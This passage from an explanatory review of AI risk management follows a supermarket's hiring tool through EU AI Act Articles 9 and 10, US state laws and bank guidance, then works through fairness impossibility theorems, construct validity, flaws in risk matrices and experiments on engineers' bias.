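The provider's judgement has less force than under the AI RMF, though. An authority can later reject it, and the provider must have documented its risk management. Dhiman gives the Act's maximum fine as 7% of global turnover, but that is for prohibited practices. The usual ceiling for breaches of the high-risk duties is 3%. The duty to reduce risks by design also applies to risks within the provider's own tolerance. Even if the hiring tool passed the provider's own test, the provider would have to remove the graduation dates if that were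 a feasible way to reduce the risk.

Providers must test their systems before putting them on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. As with ISO 31000's risk criteria, providers can't adjust the thresholds to fit the results, but they can choose lenient ones.

A probabilistic threshold accounts for uncertainty, which can change the result of a test. In the supermarket's second test, the older group's rate was 0.77 of the younger group's. But only 24 older applicants were in the top 200, so a standard 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.51 to 1.16. The tool might select both groups at almost the same rate, or it might select older applicants at half the rate of younger ones. A provider that required 95% confidence that the ratio was above 0.6 would have to collect more data or improve the tool, even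 though the measured ratio was 0.77.

Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This matters for a supermarket because many 16-year-olds apply for shop jobs and have no work history for a model to score. Companies that already manage risk under other EU laws can combine the procedures.

### Article 10 and the data

Article 10 concerns the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes its general requirement that data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether data meets this requirement depends on the system's intended purpose. For example, CVs from warehouse workers in Poland might suit a tool used there but not one for choosing cashiers in Ireland.

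According to *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, data governance includes formulating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This closely matches the construct validation in NIST's Map 2.3. The hiring tool's provider would have to state its assumption that managers' ratings represent good work. Others could then question that assumption, but stating it does not show that it is true.

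The provider must then examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. For the hiring tool, the provider could compare the ratings of men and women who did the same job, and count how many training records come from people over 55.

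Such checks can require information that companies are often not allowed to hold. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not age or sex. The age test therefore raises fewer problems than a test for disability. Article 10 originally contained its own permission to use special categories to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it.

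Under Article 4a, a provider may use special categories of personal data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A provider that corrects a bias against disabled applicants and deletes the records may therefore need to collect new ones to find out whether the bias has returned.

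Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. The supermarket could test the tool on its own applicants, which makes sense because bias can come from the way a deployer uses a system. But the article doesn't require deployers to test, so the supermarket can choose not to unless another law requires it.

### A later start and missing standards

None of the duties in Articles 9 and 10 apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them.

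| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but no longer the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans covering sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
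| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

Some hiring tools will be exempt from the new requirements even after December 2027. According to the recitals of the amending law, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them, which is a bad incentive when a model's training data go stale. It is unclear from the recital whether retraining an otherwise unchanged model counts as a change of design.

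Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: many national authorities weren't ready, and neither were the technical standards. The AI Act uses phrases such as "sufficiently representative", which are hard to apply without more detail, and relies on harmonised standards to supply it. The European Commission requests these standards from European standards bodies, reviews the results and publishes references in the EU's Official Journal to the ones it accepts. If a provider follows one of these standards, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

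In May 2023, the Commission asked two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By that update, only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, existed, and the others were still in development. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October 2026.

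EN 18286 is a standard for quality management systems that supports Article 17 of the Act, which concerns the provider's organisation (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). It therefore does not settle how much residual risk is acceptable under Article 9 or how representative data must be under Article 10.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and Dhiman calls treating one as proof of compliance a category error. Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can still build on it, using a mapping described on BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* page to connect it to their duties under the Act.

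Harmonised standards also give the committees that write them considerable influence. If a future standard contained a method for deciding whether data are representative, its committee would in effect have settled much of what the law requires from a hiring tool. Outsiders therefore have reason to want to know who sat on the committee and which objections it rejected. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

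### American states and banks

Some lawmakers in the United States have made voluntary frameworks part of a legal defence. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring. Dhiman reports that it recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets an accused company avoid liability by proving certain facts. Besides following the framework, the company had to have found and corrected the violation. This was sensible because it rewarded companies for looking for problems as well as for having the right documents.

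Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, after about two years. A company that adopted the AI RMF to qualify for the statute's defence now needs to check what the new act provides. The work may still be useful, but its legal value depended on the repealed provision.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is narrower. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, including unlawful discrimination, and a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent. A hiring tool that accidentally disadvantages older people would therefore be unlikely to breach it, though employment law might still apply. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework.

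The Texas statute refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so if NIST rewrites the profile, the defence changes without a vote in Texas. Political orders about NIST's wording, like the one that threatens Govern 3 in the AI RMF, could therefore affect a state's law even if they were never meant to.

Examiners already inspect banks, and bank regulators have long been concerned with model risk, the risk of losses or other harm from models that are wrong or misused. The OCC's 2026 guidance on model risk, Bulletin 2026-13, covers models that are neither generative (producing content) nor agentic (taking actions on a user's behalf), such as an ordinary credit-scoring model. The framework the OCC wrote for its examiners in autumn 2026 is more relevant to generative and agentic systems, such as an assistant that can move a customer's money.

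That framework has 16 components, from permitted uses and human control to testing, suppliers and internal audit. Its main principle is that controls should be stronger where failure would be worse, and that a system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This principle is a better guide than a list of technologies, which would soon be out of date.

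The OCC doesn't want examiners to treat SI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit for it. Banks instead consider how SI affects their existing credit, compliance and operational risks. This avoids duplication for lenders, since a bad loan is a credit risk whether a person or a model approved it. It is less reassuring for borrowers. If a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the error clearly counts as a compliance risk when it breaks a discrimination law, but it could easily be overlooked when it only costs the bank one customer.

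### What comparisons of the texts can show

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) identifies 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk, based on a November 2022 search of academic databases and Google. It excludes academic proposals to focus on frameworks in practical use. Government agencies published nine of the 16, and ten were published or last updated in 2022.

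Xia and colleagues compared the frameworks with Australia's eight principles for ethical AI. Eleven frameworks named the principles they were based on. All eleven covered human and environmental wellbeing, ten covered fairness, nine privacy and security, and eight accountability. They most often left out contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision, which only five covered. This may be the most useful principle for a rejected applicant.

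These figures describe an early stage of the field. The study used the August 2022 draft of the AI RMF, and the AI Act was still a proposal. The counts also depend on how the researchers matched each framework's vocabulary to the Australian list. The other five frameworks may have covered some principles without naming them.

Dhiman's August 2026 comparison covers fewer texts in more depth. He extracted the roles, risk concepts, controls and types of evidence from the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and looked for matches. He grouped the shared material into eight areas, such as data governance, human oversight and supplier management. An organisation could keep one set of records for all three texts. For instance, a bias test on the hiring tool could serve as evidence for Article 10, NIST's Measure function and an ISO auditor.

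Dhiman keeps three approaches to AI risk separate, which is the most valuable part of his analysis. The AI Act assigns risk from a list, NIST treats it as something to measure in context, and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages it. He recommends recording all three assessments so that a reassuring internal test can't replace a legal classification without anyone noticing. He illustrates the method with two worked examples on paper, a system that prioritises medical scans and one that scores credit applicants. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme in a field study. His claim that it would save effort is plausible, but he hasn't measured the savings.

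The largest collection of measures for reducing AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database, which contains 2,206. The researchers screened more than 12,000 records and consulted 104 experts, who nominated 90 more documents. They kept 47 documents from 2018 to 2026, about half from 2025. They then used a language model to classify each measure by criteria such as who should carry it out, when, and which risk it addresses, and checked the model's classifications against those of human reviewers.

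This is useful for an organisation that has found a risk and wants ideas for dealing with it, but less useful for choosing among them. The MIT researchers caution that the database shows what people have proposed, not what organisations use or how well it works. They also excluded documents about a single sector, kind of system or risk, so a detailed guide to age bias in hiring software would have been left out even if its evidence was good.

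The number of documents that recommend a measure does not show how strong the evidence for it is, because the documents draw on one another. NIST built on ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the same standard, and later frameworks borrow from NIST. If 30 documents recommend diverse review teams, they may be repeating one early suggestion that nobody tested. An effective measure might appear in only one document because a small team invented it last year. To find out whether diverse teams notice more problems, researchers would have to give the same hiring tool to different teams and count the problems each one found.

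## What theory says about measuring bias, trustworthiness and risk

Counting the problems in a hiring tool requires some agreement on what a problem is and how to measure it. Theory can settle part of this before any experiment, by showing that some combinations of goals are mathematically impossible and that some popular measures have faults anyone can check by hand.

### What a test on data can reach

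Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) wrote *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* for NIST. They described the three sources of bias that NIST later used in the AI RMF: systemic, statistical and human. They also criticized attempts to fix AI bias for concentrating on representative datasets and fair algorithms while overlooking people and institutions.

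In a typical bias test, the developer of a hiring tool sets aside the CVs of some past employees, has the tool score them, and compares the scores with the ratings managers gave those employees. The developer does this separately for men and women, or for older and younger staff. The test is good at finding statistical bias, because a tool trained on too few older workers will probably make larger errors for them.

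The test can't find systemic bias in the ratings, because it uses them as the correct answers. It also doesn't cover decisions made before the data were collected, such as where the supermarket chain advertised the jobs or whether it needed a tool at all. Human bias often enters after the tool has produced its score, when a recruiter fixes on the first number on the screen and lets it influence how they read the CV. Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of such biases doesn't ensure that they can control them, so a training session for recruiters isn't an adequate remedy.

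US law often treats disability discrimination as a question of "screen out", where someone loses a job opportunity because their disability makes them do badly on an assessment. For example, an online application form might time out after 20 minutes when a blind applicant needs 30. Schwartz and colleagues point out that comparing groups may miss such cases, and that closing the gap between groups won't necessarily prevent them.

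In *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks*, Polemi, Praça and colleagues (2024) identify a similar gap from a cybersecurity perspective. They argue that existing work on AI risk management neglects human factors and offers no metrics for social threats. Testing the data is still worthwhile because it requires few resources and is easy to repeat, but a clean result is evidence about only one of the three sources of bias.

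### Four rates and a ratio

Suppose the chain stops ranking applicants and instead has recruiters read only the CVs that score above a pass mark. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tool assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest.

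| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 50 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 89% | 77% |

The selection rate is the share of applicants in a group who pass. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who pass, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who pass. Precision is the share of passing applicants who are qualified.

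The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 31 divided by 45, or 0.69. US enforcement agencies have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and they generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, according to the guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues quote. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass 360 members of group B instead of 310. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups, so it would not apply to the chain's comparison of older and younger applicants.

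Whether the tool is fair depends on how fairness is measured. The developer can truthfully advertise that qualified people have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. A lawyer for group B can truthfully reply that the tool fails the four-fifths rule. A recruiter might add, also correctly, that 23% of the group B CVs that pass turn out to be unsuitable, against 11% for group A.

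Some of the measures are easier to calculate than others. Selection rates require only a list of applicants, their groups and their results. The other three measures require knowing who is qualified, and the chain never sees rejected applicants work. The impact ratio is attractive to auditors and regulators because it needs only selection rates, but it ignores qualifications, so even random scores would give a ratio close to 1.

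Courts also test whether chance could explain the gap. According to Schwartz and colleagues, US federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show practical significance, meaning that the gap is large enough to matter. This matters for big employers because, with enough applicants, even a gap of one percentage point can be statistically significant.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

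Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that even a better tool generally cannot equalise every measure between groups whose base rates differ. The base rate is the share of a group that has the property in question, here 50% for one group and 30% for the other.

Her proof depends on one equation, which follows from counting. In any group, the people who wrongly pass number the false positive rate times the unqualified, and those who rightly pass number the true positive rate times the qualified. Precision fixes the ratio between these two numbers. Writing p for the base rate and rearranging gives:

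false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but p, the share of people who are qualified, differs, the false positive rates must also differ. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that never passes an unqualified person.

Suppose the chain wants group B's precision to match group A's 89% while still passing 80% of qualified applicants. The equation gives a false positive rate of 4.3% for group B, so only 30 unqualified members of that group could pass instead of 70. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B. The selection rate for group B would fall to 27% and the impact ratio to 0.60, further below the four-fifths threshold than before.

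Equal selection rates have a different drawback, because the tool would have to pass 450 people from group B, which has only 300 qualified applicants. Even if it passed all 300, the other 150 would be unqualified, so precision for group B could not exceed 67%.

This result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova found both statements correct in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Because the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, ratings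 that fit Northpointe's statement had to have unequal error rates.

She also calculated how the imbalance affects sentences under a simple policy. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 40% in one group and 20% in another, then people in the first group who would never have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months more than their counterparts in the second. In hiring, applicants are harmed mainly by false negatives, which deny good workers a job, and false positives do them little harm. Applicants should therefore care most about the true positive rate, and employers about precision.

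*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions for tools that give each person a probability instead of a pass or fail. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 70% have the property. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who don't have it. A tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

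The hiring example shows why. Calibration forces the average score in each group to equal its base rate, so group A averages 0.5 and group B 0.3. Suppose that in both groups, qualified applicants score x on average and unqualified applicants score y. For group A, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so x + y = 1. For group B, 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified applicant scores 0.

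Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the theorem also applies to approximate fairness. A tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. But the conflict is mild when the groups have similar base rates. If 48% of group B were qualified instead of 30%, the original tool would have a precision of 88% for that group and an impact ratio of 0.97, and few people would object.

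These results apply to people as well as algorithms, so they don't support the argument, sometimes based on them, that algorithms in particular can't be fair. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem holds however the scores are produced, including by human judgement. A recruiter who estimated each applicant's chances by reading CVs would face the same trade-off, but nobody would have the figures needed to detect it.

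The base rate should also be questioned more than it usually is. Chouldechova calls it a constraint "that we have no direct control over", which is reasonable for a court looking at defendants, but an employer has some control. The 30% describes the people who applied, and the chain could change it by advertising in different places or describing the job more accurately.

Another reply is to choose the measure that suits the decision. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. This approach is sensible, but the AI RMF leaves the choice to the organisation. A tool will nearly always do well on one measure and badly on another, so a company that chooses after testing can nearly always find a measure that its tool passes. Recording the measure and the reason for choosing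 it before the test therefore matters as much as recording the threshold.

### Whether the measurement captures the right thing

All of these calculations used the word "qualified" as if its meaning were settled. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms attributed to biased algorithms begin with such words. Being a good worker is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. The developer has to infer it from something observable, such as managers' ratings. Construct validity, which NIST addresses in Map 2.3, depends on the assumptions behind that inference.

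Suppose that half of group B would do the job well, just as in group A, but managers at the developer's client firms underrated people like them. Only 300 of the 500 good workers then count as qualified under those ratings. The tool passes 80% of those 300 and 10% of the remaining 700, including 20 of the 200 good workers counted as unqualified. It therefore passes 260 of the 500 good workers in group B, or 52%, compared with 80% in group A. The developer's test would still show equal true positive rates of 80%, while the crude impact ratio of 0.69 would indicate a real injustice that the more refined measure missed.

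In a well-known American case that followed this pattern, hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. Many such models predicted future costs as a stand-in for future needs. But patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who don't. Jacobs and Wallach recount that Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. The usual test, whether the model predicted costs accurately for new patients, would not have exposed the fault.

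Jacobs and Wallach want developers to check reliability first, meaning whether similar inputs give similar results at different times. A model rated one New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring something else. Jacobs and Wallach then divide construct validity into seven aspects. The warning signs below are invented examples for the hiring tool.

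| Aspect | What to check | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the scores look plausible | An excellent cashier of 20 years scores 12 |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing irrelevant | Ratings reward staying late but ignore mistakes at the till |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing | Scores bear no relation to performance on a trial shift |
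| Discriminant validity | Whether it is picking up a different construct | Scores closely follow who has young children |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related outcomes that the model did not use | High scorers receive as many customer complaints as low scorers |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports well-founded ideas about the construct | Staff score no higher after training that is known to work |
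| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the scores | Applicants fill their CVs with phrases that please the software |

Agreement with other measures can mislead. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools based on arrests, but only because they share the same flaw. For the same reason, the chain would learn little by comparing its tool with a competitor's tool that was also trained on managers' ratings.

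Fairness is also a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach call it essentially contested because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. On their account, the dispute over COMPAS was about which idea of fairness to adopt, not which formula measures fairness better. Northpointe's criterion reflects the idea that a rating should mean the same thing for everyone, while ProPublica's reflects the idea that innocent people should face the same risk of a wrong rating whatever their race. Choosing between these ideas is a choice between values, and Jacobs and Wallach object to hiding that choice in mathematics, where the people it affects have little chance to take part.

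This is right about the choice, but the theorems are no less important. Whichever value the chain adopts, the arithmetic determines what it gives up, and people can't choose sensibly without knowing what that is. A group representing applicants could reasonably accept a precision of 67% and reject one of 40%.

The same checks are useful for measures of trustworthiness as a whole. Cirne and Calambur (2024), who both work at the business software company Workday, propose a single "trust score" in *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML*. They assign metrics to each of NIST's seven characteristics, multiply each metric by a weight for its importance, and add up the results. Crashes and wrong predictions, for example, lower the score.

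The proposed metric for bias is the number of reported and confirmed cases, which the provider can offset by releasing a corrected version. This metric lacks content validity because a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software assessed her can't report anything, so a secretive provider would score better than an open one. Several of the safety metrics describe good practices, such as having colleagues review a diagram of the system's design, but a system could meet them and still be dangerous. Adding the scores together also lets reliable uptime make up for discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

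The score may still help a provider track one product over time, and it does make the weights explicit. But Cirne and Calambur define trust as the willingness to interact with a system despite knowing that it can be wrong. They are referring to the willingness of paying customers, which for the hiring tool means the supermarket.

### The trouble with risk matrices

After listing its risks, an organisation has to decide which to deal with first. Many use a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists matrices among the common techniques for combining qualitative judgements, and notes that risk management standards accept qualitative as well as numerical measures. A company can therefore use a matrix for its AI systems and remain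 within the standards.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a risk matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. In the simplest version, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5 on each. A risk is high if it exceeds both cut-offs, medium if it exceeds one and low if it exceeds neither. In this example, a severity of 1 means that the tool misjudges all 2,000 applicants.

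The first risk has a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.9 (1,800 people). It exceeds only the severity cut-off, so the matrix rates it medium. The second has a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55 (1,100 people), and the matrix rates it high. But the expected loss is 810 people for the first risk and 605 for the second, so a manager who relied on the ratings would deal with the smaller risk first.

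NIST doesn't insist on ranking risks by expected loss, and other methods may also be sensible. Most people who use another method do so because they worry more about disasters, so they would place the first risk even further ahead.

Cox found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose that probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk on the chain's list. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 falls below both cut-offs, so it is rated low, and its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.065. Every medium risk on this list has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix puts all such pairs in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

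The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that part of Cox's analysis of ranking errors assumes that probability and impact are independent and evenly spread, and that the errors become more likely when impact tends to fall as probability rises. This pattern seems likely for an established AI product, because a company that found a frequent and severe fault would presumably have fixed it.

Risk matrices also lose detail. Cox calculated that users of a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, adjacent bands of likelihood and severity often differ by a factor of ten, in which case two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100.

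These faults would exist even if everyone agreed on the inputs, but assessors also disagree about those. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and long reflection did little to reduce the differences. Ball and Watt attribute the disagreement to the assessors' worldviews and beliefs, which were seldom stated. Assessors would probably disagree at least as much about harm from a hiring tool.

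A matrix is also easy to manipulate. The Ministry of Defence warns that analysts can split one accident into several that each appear less risky, and that experts who know the matrix's layout may skew their estimates to avoid attention from management. The chain could list "the tool underrates older applicants" as a separate risk for each of its 300 shops and find every entry rated green.

Supporters of risk matrices defend them on practical grounds. The Ministry of Defence recommends them for a coarse first sift and for directing attention to the most significant issues. It also recommends them because people without technical training can understand them. It advises against using them to judge the absolute level of a risk, to check numerical targets, or as the only technique for complex or severe risks. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts many of Cox's criticisms but finds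 matrices effective for getting timely results in a workshop. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticises matrices at length, acknowledges that supporters also value them when data are scarce.

Scarce data is a serious consideration for AI because the numerical alternatives to risk matrices are immature. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to estimate the probabilities of harmful events, but the method had been tested in depth only on cyberattacks assisted by language models, and the paper does not claim that it is valid for bias. A company that abandoned its risk matrix would have no established numerical model of bias to replace it.

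Better design removes some of the faults. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives each level of likelihood a numerical range and a familiar comparison. For example, it compares the level between one in ten and certainty to rolling a six on a die. That should at least reduce disagreement over what "likely" means.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) look at weather warnings in Australia and show that separate severity bands can hide a threat. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If warnings start at 10%, only the second forecast triggers one, although the first implies a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. They propose defining the bands as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", and having forecasters give a likelihood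 for each. They also devised a way to score forecasters against what later happened, so that honest and accurate estimates get the best scores.

The chain could copy both ideas by estimating the chance that an update misjudges at least 50, at least 500 and at least 1,000 people, and checking its estimates each year. This wouldn't prevent the reversal that Cox described, because any cut-off puts similar values, such as 0.45 and 0.55, in different categories. Taggart and Wilke recommend the method outside weather forecasting only where a matrix is an adequate model of the risk.

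The labels on a risk matrix also affect how well people understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered questions about imaginary floods. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix were no better at comparing risks than people who read a short text. In the second, participants averaged 10.4 correct answers out of 18 when the bands were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, to match the real increase from one band to the next, and 7.6 when they were labelled the usual 1 to 5. The experiments measured understanding rather than the quality of real decisions, which few organisations have tested. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously checked whether matrices improve risk management.

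A matrix is therefore defensible for deciding which risks to examine first, but not which to accept. The chain should keep any numbers it has beside the ratings. For risks without numbers, having two people rate each one separately would show how much the rating depends on the person.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Even a perfect ranking of risks would not settle whether anyone should trust the system. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The European Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and left most judgments of acceptability to developers.

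Their first objection is that expertise in software doesn't qualify anyone to decide for other people whether a risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. Citizens may see the same risk very differently from engineers. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but not for the people an AI system makes decisions about.

Laux and colleagues also object to assessing trustworthiness before sale, because this draws a sharp line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. They see trustworthiness as something that a system and the institution using it have to maintain through repeated checks, communication and accountability. A hiring tool that deserves trust in January might no longer deserve it in June if the company using it stops answering appeals, even if the software hasn't changed.

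Finally, they doubt that the plan would produce trust. Studies have found that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk are correlated, but it's unclear which causes which. If people accept risks because they trust the regulator, the AI Act can't create trust unless people already trust the EU to enforce it. If people trust the regulator because they find the risks acceptable, the results AI systems produce will matter more than their certificates. Some distrust is also justified, since a group that has suffered discrimination may have good reason to doubt an official assurance that satisfies everyone else.

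Laux and colleagues limited their argument to public bodies, which citizens often can't avoid. It applies less directly to a supermarket's hiring software, since applicants can look for work elsewhere, though other employers may use the same software.

There is a reasonable case for the EU's approach, and Laux and colleagues concede parts of it. Regulators can't make people trust a system, so their most promising option is to signal that it deserves trust. Developers know their systems better than a public authority would. A product safety law also has to specify when a company may sell its product. "Acceptable risk" is at least something the company can document and an inspector can dispute, whereas an official could do little with a requirement that people feel justified trust.

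The objection about timing is also weaker against the current text of the Act, since Article 9 covers a system's whole life. The objection about who decides is almost as strong as before, because the provider is still the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using a fairness metric and a risk-rating method that it also chose. If providers had to publish those choices and record what applicants' representatives thought of them, outsiders could contest them, while the people who understand the software would still make the decision.

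## Experiments on guidance, tools and test methods

Experiments, unlike theory, can show the developer of a hiring tool whether a reminder about bias or a file of past AI failures would change what its engineers build.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the oldest trials, and the one closest to the hiring example. The researchers asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write a program that predicts a person's maths ability from the biographical details in a job application. About 80% of the engineers were taking a university course that set the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then used each program to predict the results of 20,000 people whose real test results they had, so they could compare the two.

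The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do. The second group received representative data. The third received the control group's data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

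Most of the bias in the predictions came from the flawed data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers with good data worked more hours and responded more to rewards. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less erratic, and did little to reduce bias. The technical paper reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

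This is a problem for frameworks, which consist largely of reminders and advice. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget should buy records of older workers before it pays for a training course on bias. How much to spend is less clear, because the published summary gives the direction of most effects but rarely their size.

The experiment also bears on NIST's advice to use diverse teams. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. However, two men's programs tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. This is a good argument for mixed teams, but it concerns averaging finished programs, and a mixed team that discusses a single program might not get the same benefit.

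The engineers built small predictive models from a table of data in 2020, more than two years before the AI RMF existed. Since then, researchers have tested ways to help the people who make the final decision, and many tools that use language models to help people foresee harm.

In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), some participants received AI guidance on making fair decisions about income or credit, while others received feedback on their own bias. Unfairness fell among many participants in both groups. But those who received feedback objected strongly to the measure of fairness behind it, and only 8 of the 49 who received guidance said they accepted the AI's concept of fairness and recognised a bias in themselves. A recruiter might well therefore follow such a tool during a trial but ignore it afterwards.

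### Tools for foreseeing harm

A tool that helps a team notice an overlooked risk during Map can affect every later test. It is hard to tell whether people using such a tool find more harms, find more important ones, or just write more.

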